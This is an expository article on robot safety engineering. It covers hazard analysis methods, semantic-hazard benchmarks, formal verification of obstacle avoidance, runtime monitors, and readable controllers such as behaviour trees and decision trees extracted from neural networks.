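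In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues applied the SHARD guide words to a design for a robot waiter. Over six sessions, they went through its tasks, such as taking an order and picking up a cup, and asked how each could fail. They found many internal errors, such as the arm driving into the bar or the gripper holding a cup too weakly. But they repeatedly had trouble judging how much harm an error would do, because that depended on what the robot hit. Hitting a chair would be a nuisance, but hitting a child could be serious, and the guide words never prompted them to ask whether children would be present.

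Other teams had left the same gap. One earlier analysis covered a robot that helps people stand up and walk. The robot can cross a room by itself when its user calls, but the published list of hazards leaves out unrelated things that might be in the room. The Bristol team warns that a guide-word list that looks complete may mislead a manufacturer into thinking its hazard analysis is complete too.

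They therefore distinguish *mission tasks*, which the robot exists to do, from *non-mission tasks*, which it has to manage because of where it works. For a robot waiter, carrying drinks is a mission task and avoiding broken glass on the floor is a non-mission task. They suspect that most of what an autonomous robot must handle is non-mission tasks. Engineers can keep unrelated things off a factory line or have a person deal with them, but they can do neither in a café.

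Their remedy, *environmental survey hazard analysis*, begins with the surroundings. Analysts list three groups of things:

- background features, such as floor surfaces, doors, lighting and temperature
- obstacles and simple objects, sorted by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes
- agents, meaning machines, other robots, animals and people that move with a purpose.

For each item, the analysts write down how the robot would normally deal with it, how that could go wrong, what harm would follow and what might prevent it. Sorting objects by shape leaves nothing out, because every solid object has one, and the shapes correspond roughly to what a robot's sensors pick up. In the hospital corridor, "line" might remind someone of the lead between a guide dog and its owner, which a robot could try to drive across.

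Robotics researchers first tried the method at a workshop in September 2011. In less than two hours, four of them identified numerous hazards and safety measures for the robot waiter. One hazard was a doorstep that could tip the robot over onto somebody. Another group analyzed a search-and-rescue robot that might face burning rooms and sheer drops. For the drops, the group suggested measures ranging from extra sensors to an explosive bolt that would anchor the robot to the ground. Participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have ignored. But they needed help from its inventors, had trouble with one column of the worksheet, and in one session filled in the rows so haphazardly that they could have overlooked something.

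In the largest trial, in 2012, a master's student analysed a robot that guides residents around a care home. The student's list of hazards included full-height mirrors, spilt beads, people on stretchers and children who play with the robot. For staircases, the student noted that the robot might mistake the stairs for a wall, fall down them or hit the user, and proposed measures including a floor-facing sensor and a baby gate.

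These trials show that people can use the method and that it draws attention to the robot's surroundings. We can't tell how many hazards it misses, because nobody compared the lists with a second team's or with what later happened to a real robot. The student compiled the care-home list by brainstorming, without surveying a home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues say a commercial product would need a proper survey. Knowledge of the place mattered a lot. The rescue analysis was difficult because none of the researchers had enough experience of rescue work to judge whether the hazards were the right ones.

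### Comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared three of the methods in an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in 2014. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA once, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups rotated so that every method was used on every system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

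The researchers measured "recall", the number of requirements a group found divided by the total from all three methods, and "coverage", the same calculation for types of requirement, such as missing input or wrong output. The averages were:

| Method | Recall | Coverage | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

All three differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, and so was the extra time STPA took. STPA still produced slightly more requirements per hour than FMEA. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use.

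This is decent evidence that STPA prompts beginners to write down more, but weak evidence about how many hazards any method misses. The three recall figures add up to 100%, so recall here is a method's share of everything the students wrote, and a hazard that every group overlooked isn't counted. Neither measure accounts for severity, so ten trivial requirements count for more than one that would save a life. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. Only five of the students had any background in safety analysis, and the ranking might well be different among professionals.

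Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This fits the hospital example, but the case study is not a neutral test because Leveson invented STPA.

The choice of method probably matters less than these comparisons suggest, because the methods suit different faults. FMEA would catch the frozen laser, a fault tree would expose the reliance on two sensors that fail together, and STPA would identify the hazard involving the nurse behind the robot. A team with time for two analyses would do better to use both STPA and FMEA than to use either one twice. Software can search for further hazards in a simulator, but it can find only those involving things that somebody has included in the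 simulation.

### When the list has no end

All of these methods need a list of parts, flows, commands or surroundings to work through. The hospital robot has a short list of commands and works in one building. Dogramadzi and colleagues expected the effort to become prohibitive as robots took on more tasks in more places, and thought that advanced robots would have to identify new hazards themselves while they work.

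A robot that accepts any spoken instruction can face what Sinha and colleagues call *contextual hazards*, which depend on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state. For example, turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times. Many contextual hazards are also *semantic*, meaning they depend on what things are and what people do with them. A robot told to "clean the kitchen" must not mix bleach with ammonia, even though the instruction doesn't mention either chemical. Handing someone a bowl of blueberries is harmless unless that person is a one-year-old, who could choke on a whole berry.

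The blueberries would pass the hospital robot's safety requirement because the harm comes later, when the child eats them. Sinha and colleagues say semantic hazards differ from collisions in this delay and in their dependence on context, although they regard the two kinds of hazard as ends of a spectrum.

As with the conditions in the hospital corridor, there are too many combinations of objects to list. A home with 1,000 kinds of object has 499,500 pairs, and a table that assessed each object separately would not show the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia.

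A broad rule can replace many entries in a list of hazards. "Never give a small child anything that could block its airway" covers blueberries, grapes, coins and toys that don't exist yet. But the rule only works if the robot recognises that a blueberry could block a small child's airway and that the person in front of it is a small child. This shifts work from the analyst who writes the list to the model that applies the rule.

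### Testing a model's judgement of hazards

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built the ASIMOV benchmark, a test of that judgement with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They used text and image generators to turn real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries into situations that a robot should recognise as undesirable. They also developed a way to generate "constitutions", sets of written rules for the model that controls a robot.

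Hospital reports are a sensible starting point because they record real injuries, including some that a group of engineers might never think of. But most of these injuries happened without a robot present. A robot can do harm in ways that a person would not, for example by continuing to close its gripper on someone's hand after they scream.

A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, uses text, images and video. It tests whether a model can estimate how likely and how severe an injury is, respond before an accident happens, and take account of the robot's physical limits, such as a gripper that cannot hold certain objects steadily. The video set has 287 examples, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library. That is small for a safety test, because a model that got all 287 right could still be wrong on about 1% of similar videos.

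Each of those examples consists of a video, a written question and a written answer, and none involves controlling a robot's motors. The score therefore doesn't measure several things that the robot has to get right. In a kitchen, nobody asks the robot whether blueberries are dangerous for this child, so it has to notice the problem unprompted. It also has to answer in time, since the hospital robot travels two metres at full speed while a model takes two seconds to respond.

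The answer also has to determine what the robot does. Sinha and colleagues describe *reasoning-action misalignment*, in which a robot produces a sensible plan and then acts against it, or does the right thing for the wrong reasons. Even when the action matches the plan, the robot can execute it badly. For example, it may correctly decide to pick up a bag of chips but crush the bag.

The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose a robot notices 95% of the hazards it meets, judges 95% of those correctly and acts on 95% of its correct judgements. It then handles about 86% of the hazards properly, although a question-and-answer test would show 95%.

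A model's wrong answers to safety questions are more informative than its right ones. If it answers that whole blueberries are fine for a one-year-old, its developers have good reason not to use it in a nursery robot. A correct answer doesn't show that the robot will act on it, so the developers still have to put a bowl of blueberries in front of the robot and see what it hands over.

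## Mathematical proof for hand-written controllers

A hazard analysis produces requirements, such as "after losing track of a person nearby, stay stopped until staff confirm that the path is clear". If the controller is hand-written, engineers can sometimes use techniques called *formal methods* to prove that it meets such a requirement in every situation that a mathematical model allows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contrasts these techniques with testing and simulation, which can reveal faults but show correct behaviour only in the scenarios tested.

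### One argument for every speed

Suppose a robot is driving at speed $v$ towards a wall, the gap to the wall is $g$, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. Suppose also that $g$ is larger than this when braking begins. From then on, the gap shrinks at the rate $v$. The stopping distance shrinks as well, because the speed is falling:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{v^2}{2b}\right) = \frac{v}{b}\cdot(-b) = -v$$

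The gap to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the gap stays larger until the robot stops short of the wall.

This argument covers all of the infinitely many possible speeds, gaps and braking powers. A thousand successful tests at 1 m/s would not strictly prove anything about what happens at 0.9 m/s.

The statement "the gap exceeds the stopping distance" is an *invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and nothing the robot does makes it false. The states that satisfy it form a forward-invariant set. The hard part of a proof is usually finding the invariant. "The gap is greater than zero" doesn't work, because a robot can satisfy it and still be too close to stop in time.

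### Temporal logic

Requirements in ordinary language leave room for argument. If the robot must stay stopped until staff confirm that the path is clear, has something gone wrong when nobody ever confirms it? *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of states, forces engineers to decide. Its main operators are:

- $G\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now and in every later state
- $F\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or at some later time
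- $\varphi\;U\;\psi$: $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, and $\psi$ does become true at some point.

A first attempt at the requirement might be

$$G\,(\text{lost} \rightarrow (\text{stopped}\;U\;\text{clear}))$$

This formula has two faults. It requires the robot to be standing still in the same instant that it loses track of the person, but from 1 m/s it needs about a second to stop. "Stopped" should therefore be "halting", meaning braking or standing still. The formula also counts a run as a failure if staff never confirm, even though the robot did nothing but wait. The "weak until" operator, $\varphi\;W\;\psi$, fixes this because it also allows $\varphi$ to stay true forever:

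$$G\,(\text{lost} \rightarrow (\text{halting}\;W\;\text{clear}))$$

The hospital can then write a separate requirement for how quickly staff must answer.

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies this formula. Engineers therefore distinguish *safety* properties, which rule out bad events, from *liveness* properties such as $F\,\text{delivered}$, which require something good to happen eventually.

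### Model checking

A *model checker* is a program that tests a formula against every possible run of a finite model. For this requirement, engineers might keep only four facts about the hospital robot: whether it is driving or halting, whether a person nearby is absent, tracked or lost, whether staff have confirmed, and whether a new job is waiting. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Beginning with the starting states, the program follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. It then either has proved the formula for the model or can print a counterexample.

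Suppose a programmer wrote the sensible rule "when a new job arrives, clear the memory of the old one", and that memory also holds the robot's record of people it has lost sight of. The model checker would print a sequence of events in which a patient falls below the laser's line of sight, the robot halts, the dispatch computer sends a job, and the robot clears its memory and drives off. Testers would find this error only if they happened to send a job while the robot was halted. The model checker would find it because the model allows a job to arrive at any time.

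The drawback is the number of states. If engineers divide a corridor 20 m long and 2 m wide into 10 cm squares, the robot has 4,000 possible positions, and so does each person. One robot and three people have $4{,}000^4$, or about 256 trillion, combinations of positions, without counting their speeds. Researchers call this problem *state explosion*.

*Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control* (Kiekbusch, 2016) describes this problem in RAVON, an autonomous off-road robot. Its controller is a network of more than 400 components. Each does a simple job, such as driving ahead or turning left, and the connections between them produce the robot's overall movement. Even if each component had only two states, the network would have about $10^{120}$ states. Testing the network is also difficult, because a fault may lie in the connections rather than in a component,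 and a redundant component can hide the fault by compensating for it.

Kiekbusch modelled the components as *timed automata* (finite-state machines with clocks) and checked them with the tool UPPAAL. She added automata for the sensors, for sensor failures and for scenes around the robot, which let her check how the robot responds to an obstacle and not only how the network responds to a signal.

She also reduced the network before checking it. *Slicing* removes components that cannot affect the requirement being checked. To check whether the robot stops for an obstacle ahead, for example, engineers could probably drop a component that only controls a status light. *Abstraction* replaces detailed components with simpler ones. If the simpler version can do everything the original can, and perhaps more, a proof about it also holds for the original. But a counterexample might be a false alarm,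 because it may use behaviour the original doesn't have.

Kiekbusch applied these techniques to RAVON's network, which shows that model checking can be useful for a real robot of that size. But each proof covers only the parts that matter for one requirement, not all 400 components. It also depends on the slice including every relevant part. If the status light shares a processor with the brakes and can delay them, a slice based on the network diagram would leave out the light even though it could cause a crash.

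### Choosing a controller by probability

Ordinary model checking gives a yes-or-no answer, while *probabilistic* model checking calculates how likely an outcome is, so it can compare controllers even when none is perfect. It usually represents the system as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the available actions in each state and the probability of each next state after each action. A requirement might be $P_{>0.999}\,[G\,\neg\text{accident}]$, meaning that the probability of never having an accident must be above 99.9%.

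*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a work cell at a UK manufacturer, where an operator passes metal parts to a robot arm, which holds them in a spot welder. The operator might reach across the workbench while the arm is there, enter the area around the machines, or come close to the welder while it is throwing sparks. A separate safety controller detects these situations, makes the cell safe, and then lets work resume.

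To make the cell safe when someone is near the active welder, the controller could switch everything off with a visual warning, switch everything off with both a visual and an audible warning, put the machines on standby, or let the operator guide the arm by hand. Afterwards it could continue the weld or start again with a new part. The researchers scored these options manually. For example, switching off with a visual warning scored 9 for disruption, and standby scored 7.5. The options for all the hazards together form a *design space* of possible controllers.

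A search program modelled on natural selection then proposed controllers, and a model checker calculated each one's productivity, nuisance to the operator and risk. The search rejected any controller that could leave the cell stuck partway through a job. It produced a set of controllers, none better than another on every measure, and the engineers chose one. Software helped turn their choice into executable code.

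Gleirscher and colleagues report that their controller made the work cell more useful while keeping it largely free of accidents. They ran the code in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the cell that can also exchange data with the real machines, and varied how long a simulated operator waited at four points. They did not evaluate the controller in the physical cell, partly because they had limited access to the laboratory, so the evidence for the real machines is indirect.

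The result also depends on the model of the operator. In the evolutionary search, the simulated operator chooses among the available actions with equal probability. A real operator who is behind schedule may take the same shortcut past the welder twenty times a day. A second analysis approximates the worst case, in which the operator's actions trigger the safety controller as much as possible. The worst case is better for judging whether the controller is safe, while the random operator is more useful for estimating how often the controller will interrupt work.

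### Reachable sets

Dividing a corridor into squares loses detail about motion. The alternative is to calculate the reachable set directly. The hospital robot's 2.25 m gap is a simple example. The robot can travel 0.6 m before it stops, and a person can move up to 1.65 m in that time. If the regions they can reach don't overlap, the robot will have stopped before they touch.

The regions that most robots could reach have complicated shapes because the robots can turn and change speed. Software therefore uses simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are guaranteed to contain these regions. The robot will avoid the unsafe set if the box stays clear of it, but the check is inconclusive if they touch, because the robot might never enter that part of the box.

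The overestimate can be large. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m. In one second it goes round twice and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but a box based on distance travelled extends 4 m in every direction. They therefore also measure how far the obstacle is from the robot's actual path.

A *hybrid automaton* is a model of a system, such as a robot, that combines software steps with continuous motion. It has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", with equations of motion for each mode and rules for switching between them. Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that reachability is *undecidable* for general hybrid automata, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether such a system can get into a given unsafe state. A hybrid automaton can simulate any computer program by storing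 the program's numbers in its continuous variables, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

This means that every tool is limited in some way, though a proof for a particular robot is still possible, as the example of the wall shows. Some tools accept only simpler kinds of motion; SpaceEx, for example, focuses on systems whose equations are linear in each mode. Some calculate an overestimate for only a limited time, such as the next ten seconds. Others need a person to supply the invariant.

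### A proof of obstacle avoidance

*Theorem provers* are in the last group. A person guides the proof and the software checks every step. Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a prover for systems that mix software steps with continuous motion. KeYmaera automated about 85% of their proof steps, but they supplied the crucial invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic themselves.

They studied the *dynamic window* algorithm, a common way for wheeled robots to avoid obstacles. In each control cycle, the robot considers the arcs it could drive along, discards those on which it could not stop in time, and picks the remaining arc that best suits its goal. The proof shows that every remaining arc is safe, so it applies to any rule for choosing among them. In the model, the robot may brake at any time, may stay stopped, and may start a new arc at full acceleration only if its distance to every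 obstacle is large enough.

"Large enough" depends on what the proof is meant to establish. *Static safety* means that the robot never touches an obstacle that stays still. *Passive safety* means that the robot never touches anything, moving or not, while the robot itself is moving. This is the same as the hospital robot's requirement. The distance condition for passive safety is

$$\text{distance} > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(v+V)\right)$$

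Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration, $\varepsilon$ the longest time between commands, and $V$ the highest speed of any obstacle.

The term $v^2/2b$ is the robot's braking distance. Braking takes a time $v/b$, in which a person walks up to $Vv/b$. The rest of the formula accounts for the delay before the next command. The robot may speed up during this delay, covering $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ while the person covers $\varepsilon V$. It then has to brake from a higher speed, $v + A\varepsilon$. The extra distance that the robot and the person travel during braking is $A/b$ times their combined distance during the delay, which gives the factor $(A/b + 1)$. Setting $V = 0$ gives the condition for static safety.

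With the hospital robot's figures ($v = 1$ m/s, $b = A = 1$ m/s², $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, $V = 1.5$ m/s), the required distances are:

| | Robot may speed up in the next cycle | Robot holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety (walls, parked trolleys) | 0.71 m | 0.60 m |
| Passive safety (people) | 2.51 m | 2.25 m |

Mitsch and colleagues also proved a refined version that accounts for the robot's actual acceleration, and the right-hand column uses this version. That column is the relevant one here because a robot at its top speed can't go any faster.

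The invariant for passive safety is that, while the robot is moving, the gap is larger than $v^2/2b + Vv/b$. The argument about the wall still works because, during braking, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most $v + V$, and the required gap shrinks at exactly $v + V$.

Even a proved formula can be applied incorrectly. A table of passive-safety distances in the same article gives 0.61 m for a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with $b = A = 1$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ s, but the formula gives 1.70 m. The table seems to repeat the distances for static safety. An engineer who copied the number would build a robot that the proof doesn't cover.

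### What passive safety leaves out

A robot can satisfy passive safety by stopping in front of someone who is walking too fast to avoid it. *Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave enough room for the other party to stop too. This adds $V^2/2b_o + \tau V$ to the distance the robot must keep, where $V$ is the other party's speed, $b_o$ their braking deceleration and $\tau$ their reaction time. For a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s, reacts in half a second and slows at 1.5 m/s², the extra distance is 1.5 m.

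Passive safety also covers people behind the robot, so as the nurse with the chart catches up, the robot has to brake while she is still more than 2 m away and stops by the time she reaches it. In a busy corridor, the robot would hardly move. Even if it only has to pass a person 1.25 m away, the formula limits its steady speed to about 0.58 m/s.

*Passive orientation safety* avoids this by making the robot responsible only for obstacles it can see, such as those in front and to the sides. The robot must also be able to stop within the area it can see. Under this definition, the nurse who walks into the braking robot is at fault, so the theorem holds even though the collision would violate the hospital's requirement. A hospital should therefore check which definition the engineers used before relying on a proof.

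Liveness is harder to prove than safety, because people can always get in the way. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot can get through a crossing, but only by assuming that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. Two visitors who stop to talk in a doorway break that assumption. The robot then needs a person or another rule to get the linen delivered.

### When an assumption fails

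The proof of passive safety assumes accurate sensors, brakes that deliver $b$, and people who move no faster than $V$. The table shows what happens if the hospital robot relies on the 2.25 m condition and one of these assumptions is wrong. In each case, a person walks or runs straight at the robot, which starts to brake one control cycle after it measures a gap of 2.25 m.

| What is wrong | Gap the robot needed | Robot's speed at contact |
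|---|---|---|
| Wet floor halves the braking power | 4.25 m | 0.56 m/s |
| The person is running at 3 m/s | 3.90 m | 0.51 m/s |
| The laser reads half a metre too far | 2.75 m | 0.30 m/s |

The robot has slowed down somewhat in all three cases, so these failures are milder than not braking at all. But if the laser misses the person completely, the robot doesn't brake and hits them at 1 m/s.

Engineers can include such errors in the model if they can state a maximum size for them. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of the theorem for errors in the robot's position, errors in its measured speed, and weak brakes. A position error of up to 5 cm adds 5 cm to the required distance. For brakes that may deliver only half their power, the formula uses $b/2$ in place of $b$, which gives the 4.25 m in the table.

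Every such allowance makes the robot more cautious. If a hospital assumes wet floors and running visitors at all times, its robot needs a gap of 7.4 m at full speed, and few corridors would have that much clear space during the day. The theorem doesn't determine which limits to use, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. If 1 visitor in 1,000 runs, the proof for walking speeds covers the other 999, and the hospital has to judge whether that is good enough.

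### Which methods researchers use

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to robots that move around. Some papers used more than one method:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Run-time verification (checking the robot while it works) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
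| Automatic construction of plans | 17 |
| Automatic construction of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

Model checking probably leads the survey's count because it needs less human guidance than theorem proving and produces counterexamples that engineers can use. But the survey's search terms included model checking, theorem proving and run-time verification, and Azaiez and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the counts for those three relative to methods they didn't name. They also left out the publisher Springer's database. The figures count research papers, so they don't show how many robots in service have been analysed with these methods.

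Combinations of methods are becoming more common, appearing in 31 of the papers (17%) in the 2025 survey, compared with 13% in an earlier one. Only 31 papers dealt with a component based on machine learning, such as a neural network, although the number has been rising since 2018. Run-time verification has grown substantially since 2013, and it is directly relevant to the main objection to proofs about robots.

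### The model and the robot

A proof applies to a model of the robot. The robot the hospital buys may have worn tyres, loose cables or programming errors that the model leaves out. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that any model deviates from the real system to some extent, and that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic.

A method called *ModelPlex* keeps checking the model while the robot works. Engineers use a theorem prover to turn the verified model into a set of arithmetic conditions, called a *monitor*, which the robot's computer can evaluate quickly. In each cycle, the monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model allows the change. It also checks the controller's decision. If the decision is to accelerate, the distance condition must hold. If either check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action, such as stopping.

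The monitor closes part of this gap because it checks the controller's actual commands, so it can catch a programming error that the model doesn't contain. Engineers could even replace the controller used in the proof with a different route planner or a neural network, and the monitor would still reject an unsafe acceleration.

The monitor works best when a deviation shows up early. If the laser picks up a running visitor 10 m away, the monitor can detect within a few readings that the visitor is faster than 1.5 m/s, and the robot has plenty of time to stop. A wet floor is harder to detect in time, because its effect shows up only when the robot brakes. Suppose the robot brakes for a person 2.25 m away. One cycle later its speed has dropped by 0.05 m/s instead of the 0.1 m/s the model predicts, and the monitor raises the alarm. But the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it needed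 to start braking at 4.25 m. The monitor would help here only if the robot tested its brakes before anyone was near, for example each time it entered a corridor.

The monitor also depends on the same sensors as the controller. Suppose the laser freezes on a scan of an almost empty corridor while the robot drives on at 1 m/s. Every wall and trolley then appears to move along with the robot at the same speed. The model allows obstacles to move at up to 1.5 m/s, so a monitor built from it could accept these readings. The rule "brake if successive scans are exactly identical" from the hazard analysis would catch the fault, but someone has to add it to the monitor.

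## Controllers that people can read, and tests of whether people predict them

A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, but a person who can read the controller may notice a problem that nobody listed. *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms* (Jones, 2020) argues that a safety analysis has to "say what a robot might do in any given situation". For all but very simple neural networks, that generally means running the network. The alternative is for engineers or a training process to build the controller only from parts whose effects a person can work out.

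Restricting a controller to a form people can read may reduce performance, since the best controller may not fit that form. The restriction helps only if people who read the controller correctly predict what the robot will do.

### State machines and behaviour trees

A *finite state machine* has a fixed list of modes, and the robot is in one of them at a time. Each mode sets the robot's outputs, and each transition between modes has a condition that triggers it. The hospital robot might have the modes "driving", "braking", "waiting for staff" and "charging", and switch from driving to braking when a person comes too close.

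A diagram of a small state machine is easy to read, but a larger machine can have many more transitions. With $n$ modes there are up to $n(n-1)$, which is 12 for 4 modes and 380 for 20. An event such as a person stepping into the robot's path also needs its own transition from every mode in which the robot moves. If an engineer adds the mode "backing out of the lift" and forgets the transition to braking, the robot could reverse into people.

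A *behaviour tree* can keep that check in one place. Game developers used these trees to control computer characters before roboticists adopted them. At regular intervals, the program sends a signal called a *tick* to the root of the tree. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns *success*, *failure* or *running*, which means that an action needs more time. The leaves test conditions or carry out actions, and the inner nodes pass the tick to their children:

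- A *sequence* ticks its children in order and stops at the first that returns failure or running. It returns success if they all succeed.
- A *selector* ticks its children in order and stops at the first that returns success or running. It returns failure if they all fail.

Here is a small tree for the hospital robot, which ticks it every 0.1 s:

```
selector
    sequence
        person closer than 2.25 m?
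        brake
    sequence
        job waiting?
        drive along the route
    stand still
```

Suppose the robot is delivering linen at 1 m/s and a visitor is walking towards it, 2.4 m away. The selector ticks the first sequence, which fails because its condition returns failure. The selector then ticks the second sequence, where "Job waiting?" returns success and "drive along the route" returns running, so the tick ends there. By the next tick the gap is 2.15 m. The first condition now succeeds and "brake" returns running, so the selector doesn't reach the driving sequence. The robot stops after ten more ticks, with 15 cm to spare.

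If the visitor then faints in front of the stopped robot and falls below the laser's line of sight, the check "person closer than 2.25 m?" returns failure at the next tick. Because a job is still waiting, the robot drives at the person on the floor. Anyone who thinks of this situation can find the flaw by reading the tree, and can fix it by adding a branch between the two sequences that keeps the robot stopped when it has lost track of a person nearby and staff haven't given the all-clear.

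Readers can still misread details of the notation. Some behaviour trees use nodes with memory, which resume at the child that last returned "running". If the selector above had memory, the tree would look almost the same on paper, but the selector would go straight back to "drive along the route" at every tick and would not check for people again until the robot reached its destination.

### Trees that evolved for a swarm of 25 robots

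An engineer who writes a behaviour tree presumably understands it, but it is less obvious whether people can understand one that a computer has generated. Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) explored this in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, using kilobots, small cheap robots that move by vibrating. They put 25 kilobots in a circular "nest" in the middle of an arena, with a 10 cm gap between the nest and a surrounding "food" region. A robot that entered the food region counted as picking up an item, which it delivered by returning to the nest.

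An evolutionary algorithm designed the trees. It began with 25 random trees and scored each one in ten five-minute simulations. It kept the best three unchanged, then recombined and altered the better trees to fill the remaining places. It repeated this for 200 generations, and the researchers ran the whole process 25 times, which took 1.1 million simulations.

The score was the food collected as a share of the most the robots could collect by shuttling along the shortest path. The best tree scored 0.075 over 200 new simulations and 0.058 over 20 runs with real kilobots. The researchers' formula gives a maximum of about 300 items in five minutes, so those scores correspond to roughly 23 and 17 items. A tree that only drives forward scores about 0.03, because kilobots veer off in arcs and some happen to come back.

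The same tree had scored 0.104 during evolution. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones, which probably explains why the tree's score fell more when it was retested in simulation than when it was moved to real robots.

Jones and colleagues then removed the redundant parts of the tree by hand, which left a selector with three clauses:

1. Outside the food region, drive forward.
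2. Inside it, turn left and drive forward by turns until out again.
3. If the second clause fails, turn left some more.

The third clause contains a test of whether the robot's estimate of its distance from the nest has fallen by 59 mm since the last tick. The robot works out this estimate from its neighbours' messages and averages it over five ticks, using 500 mm for any tick outside the nest without a message. If a message then puts the nest 100 mm away, the average drops by 80 mm at once, so the test may sometimes succeed. Jones and colleagues conclude that it always fails, because a kilobot moving at 8 mm/s covers only 4 mm in the half second between ticks. The only consequence of a success is an extra left turn, but even though they designed the estimate, they seem to have overlooked the difference between it and the real distance.

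Jones and colleagues warn that understanding one robot's tree isn't enough to predict the swarm, whose behaviour depends on many interactions between the robots and with their surroundings. They expect readable controllers to help with this eventually. Their trees were small partly because kilobots have very little memory. Larger trees might have helped the robots collect more food but been harder to analyse.

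### Trees that evolved on board

A later paper, *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019), moved the evolution onto the robots. Nine wheeled robots with graphics processors had to push a frisbee in one direction across an arena. Each robot evolved its own population of 256 trees in simulation and exchanged the best ones with the others. Every two minutes, it loaded its current best tree and ran it in the real arena. In some of the 20 runs, the robots evolved good controllers in under 15 minutes.

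The score was the frisbee's average speed in the right direction, as a fraction of a robot's top speed. At the end of the runs, it averaged 0.21 in simulation and 0.085 in the arena. The researchers found a statistically significant difference in only two runs and attribute the differences in the other runs to sampling error. That explanation is too generous, because a single two-minute trial is a weak test and the arena score was lower than the simulation score in 19 of the 20 runs.

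For the analysis, they chose a tree that had spread to seven of the nine robots. It had 134 nodes. A program removed every part that could not affect the robot's behaviour, such as anything in a sequence after a child that always fails. Nine nodes remained. They describe two behaviours:

- If the frisbee is directly ahead, drive forward if facing roughly the right way, and otherwise turn.
- If it isn't, circle anticlockwise until it comes into view, then steer towards it.

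The researchers could explain from the tree's nine nodes how a robot finds the frisbee, but they had to run simulations to find out what happens next. A single robot often pushes the frisbee in a circle, while two robots side by side correct each other and push it steadily. With up to seven robots, the swarm's performance grew faster than its size. None of this is apparent from the nodes, and part of it comes from a standard collision-avoidance branch that the researchers had put above every evolved tree for another purpose.

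Understanding the tree did let the researchers improve it. They adjusted four of its numbers by hand so that one robot could push the frisbee more reliably. In simulation, a lone robot's score rose from 0.039 to 0.12, and the swarm's rose from 0.27 to 0.30.

The difficulty of predicting a swarm's behavior from its individual controllers can also arise with only two robots. In a hospital corridor, two robots that each give way to the other could block a doorway indefinitely, even though each robot's controller looks sensible when read alone.

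### Turning a neural network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* is simpler than a behaviour tree. Each inner node compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf is a command. Training a good one directly is difficult, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, first trained a neural network and then made a decision tree imitate it. They call this method VIPER:

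1. Run the network on the task and record which action it chooses in each state.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, so record what the network would do there.
4. Add the new examples and fit another tree. After many rounds, keep the best tree.

A tree that copies 99% of the network's actions may still be useless if the other 1% includes braking for people. VIPER therefore picks examples more often when a mistake would be costly:

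$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the network would collect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first took action $a$. Suppose the hospital robot's expected total reward is 10 in an empty corridor, and 9.9 if it brakes there for no reason, so the weight is 0.1. With a person close ahead, the expected total is 9.5 if it brakes and −90 if it speeds up, so the weight is 99.5. Relative to the first state, the second then appears in the training data about a thousand times as often as it would without the weighting.

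Decision trees are easier to verify than neural networks because they divide the possible states into flat-sided blocks and output the same command throughout each one. If the equations of motion are linear, a solver can check all the states in a block at once.

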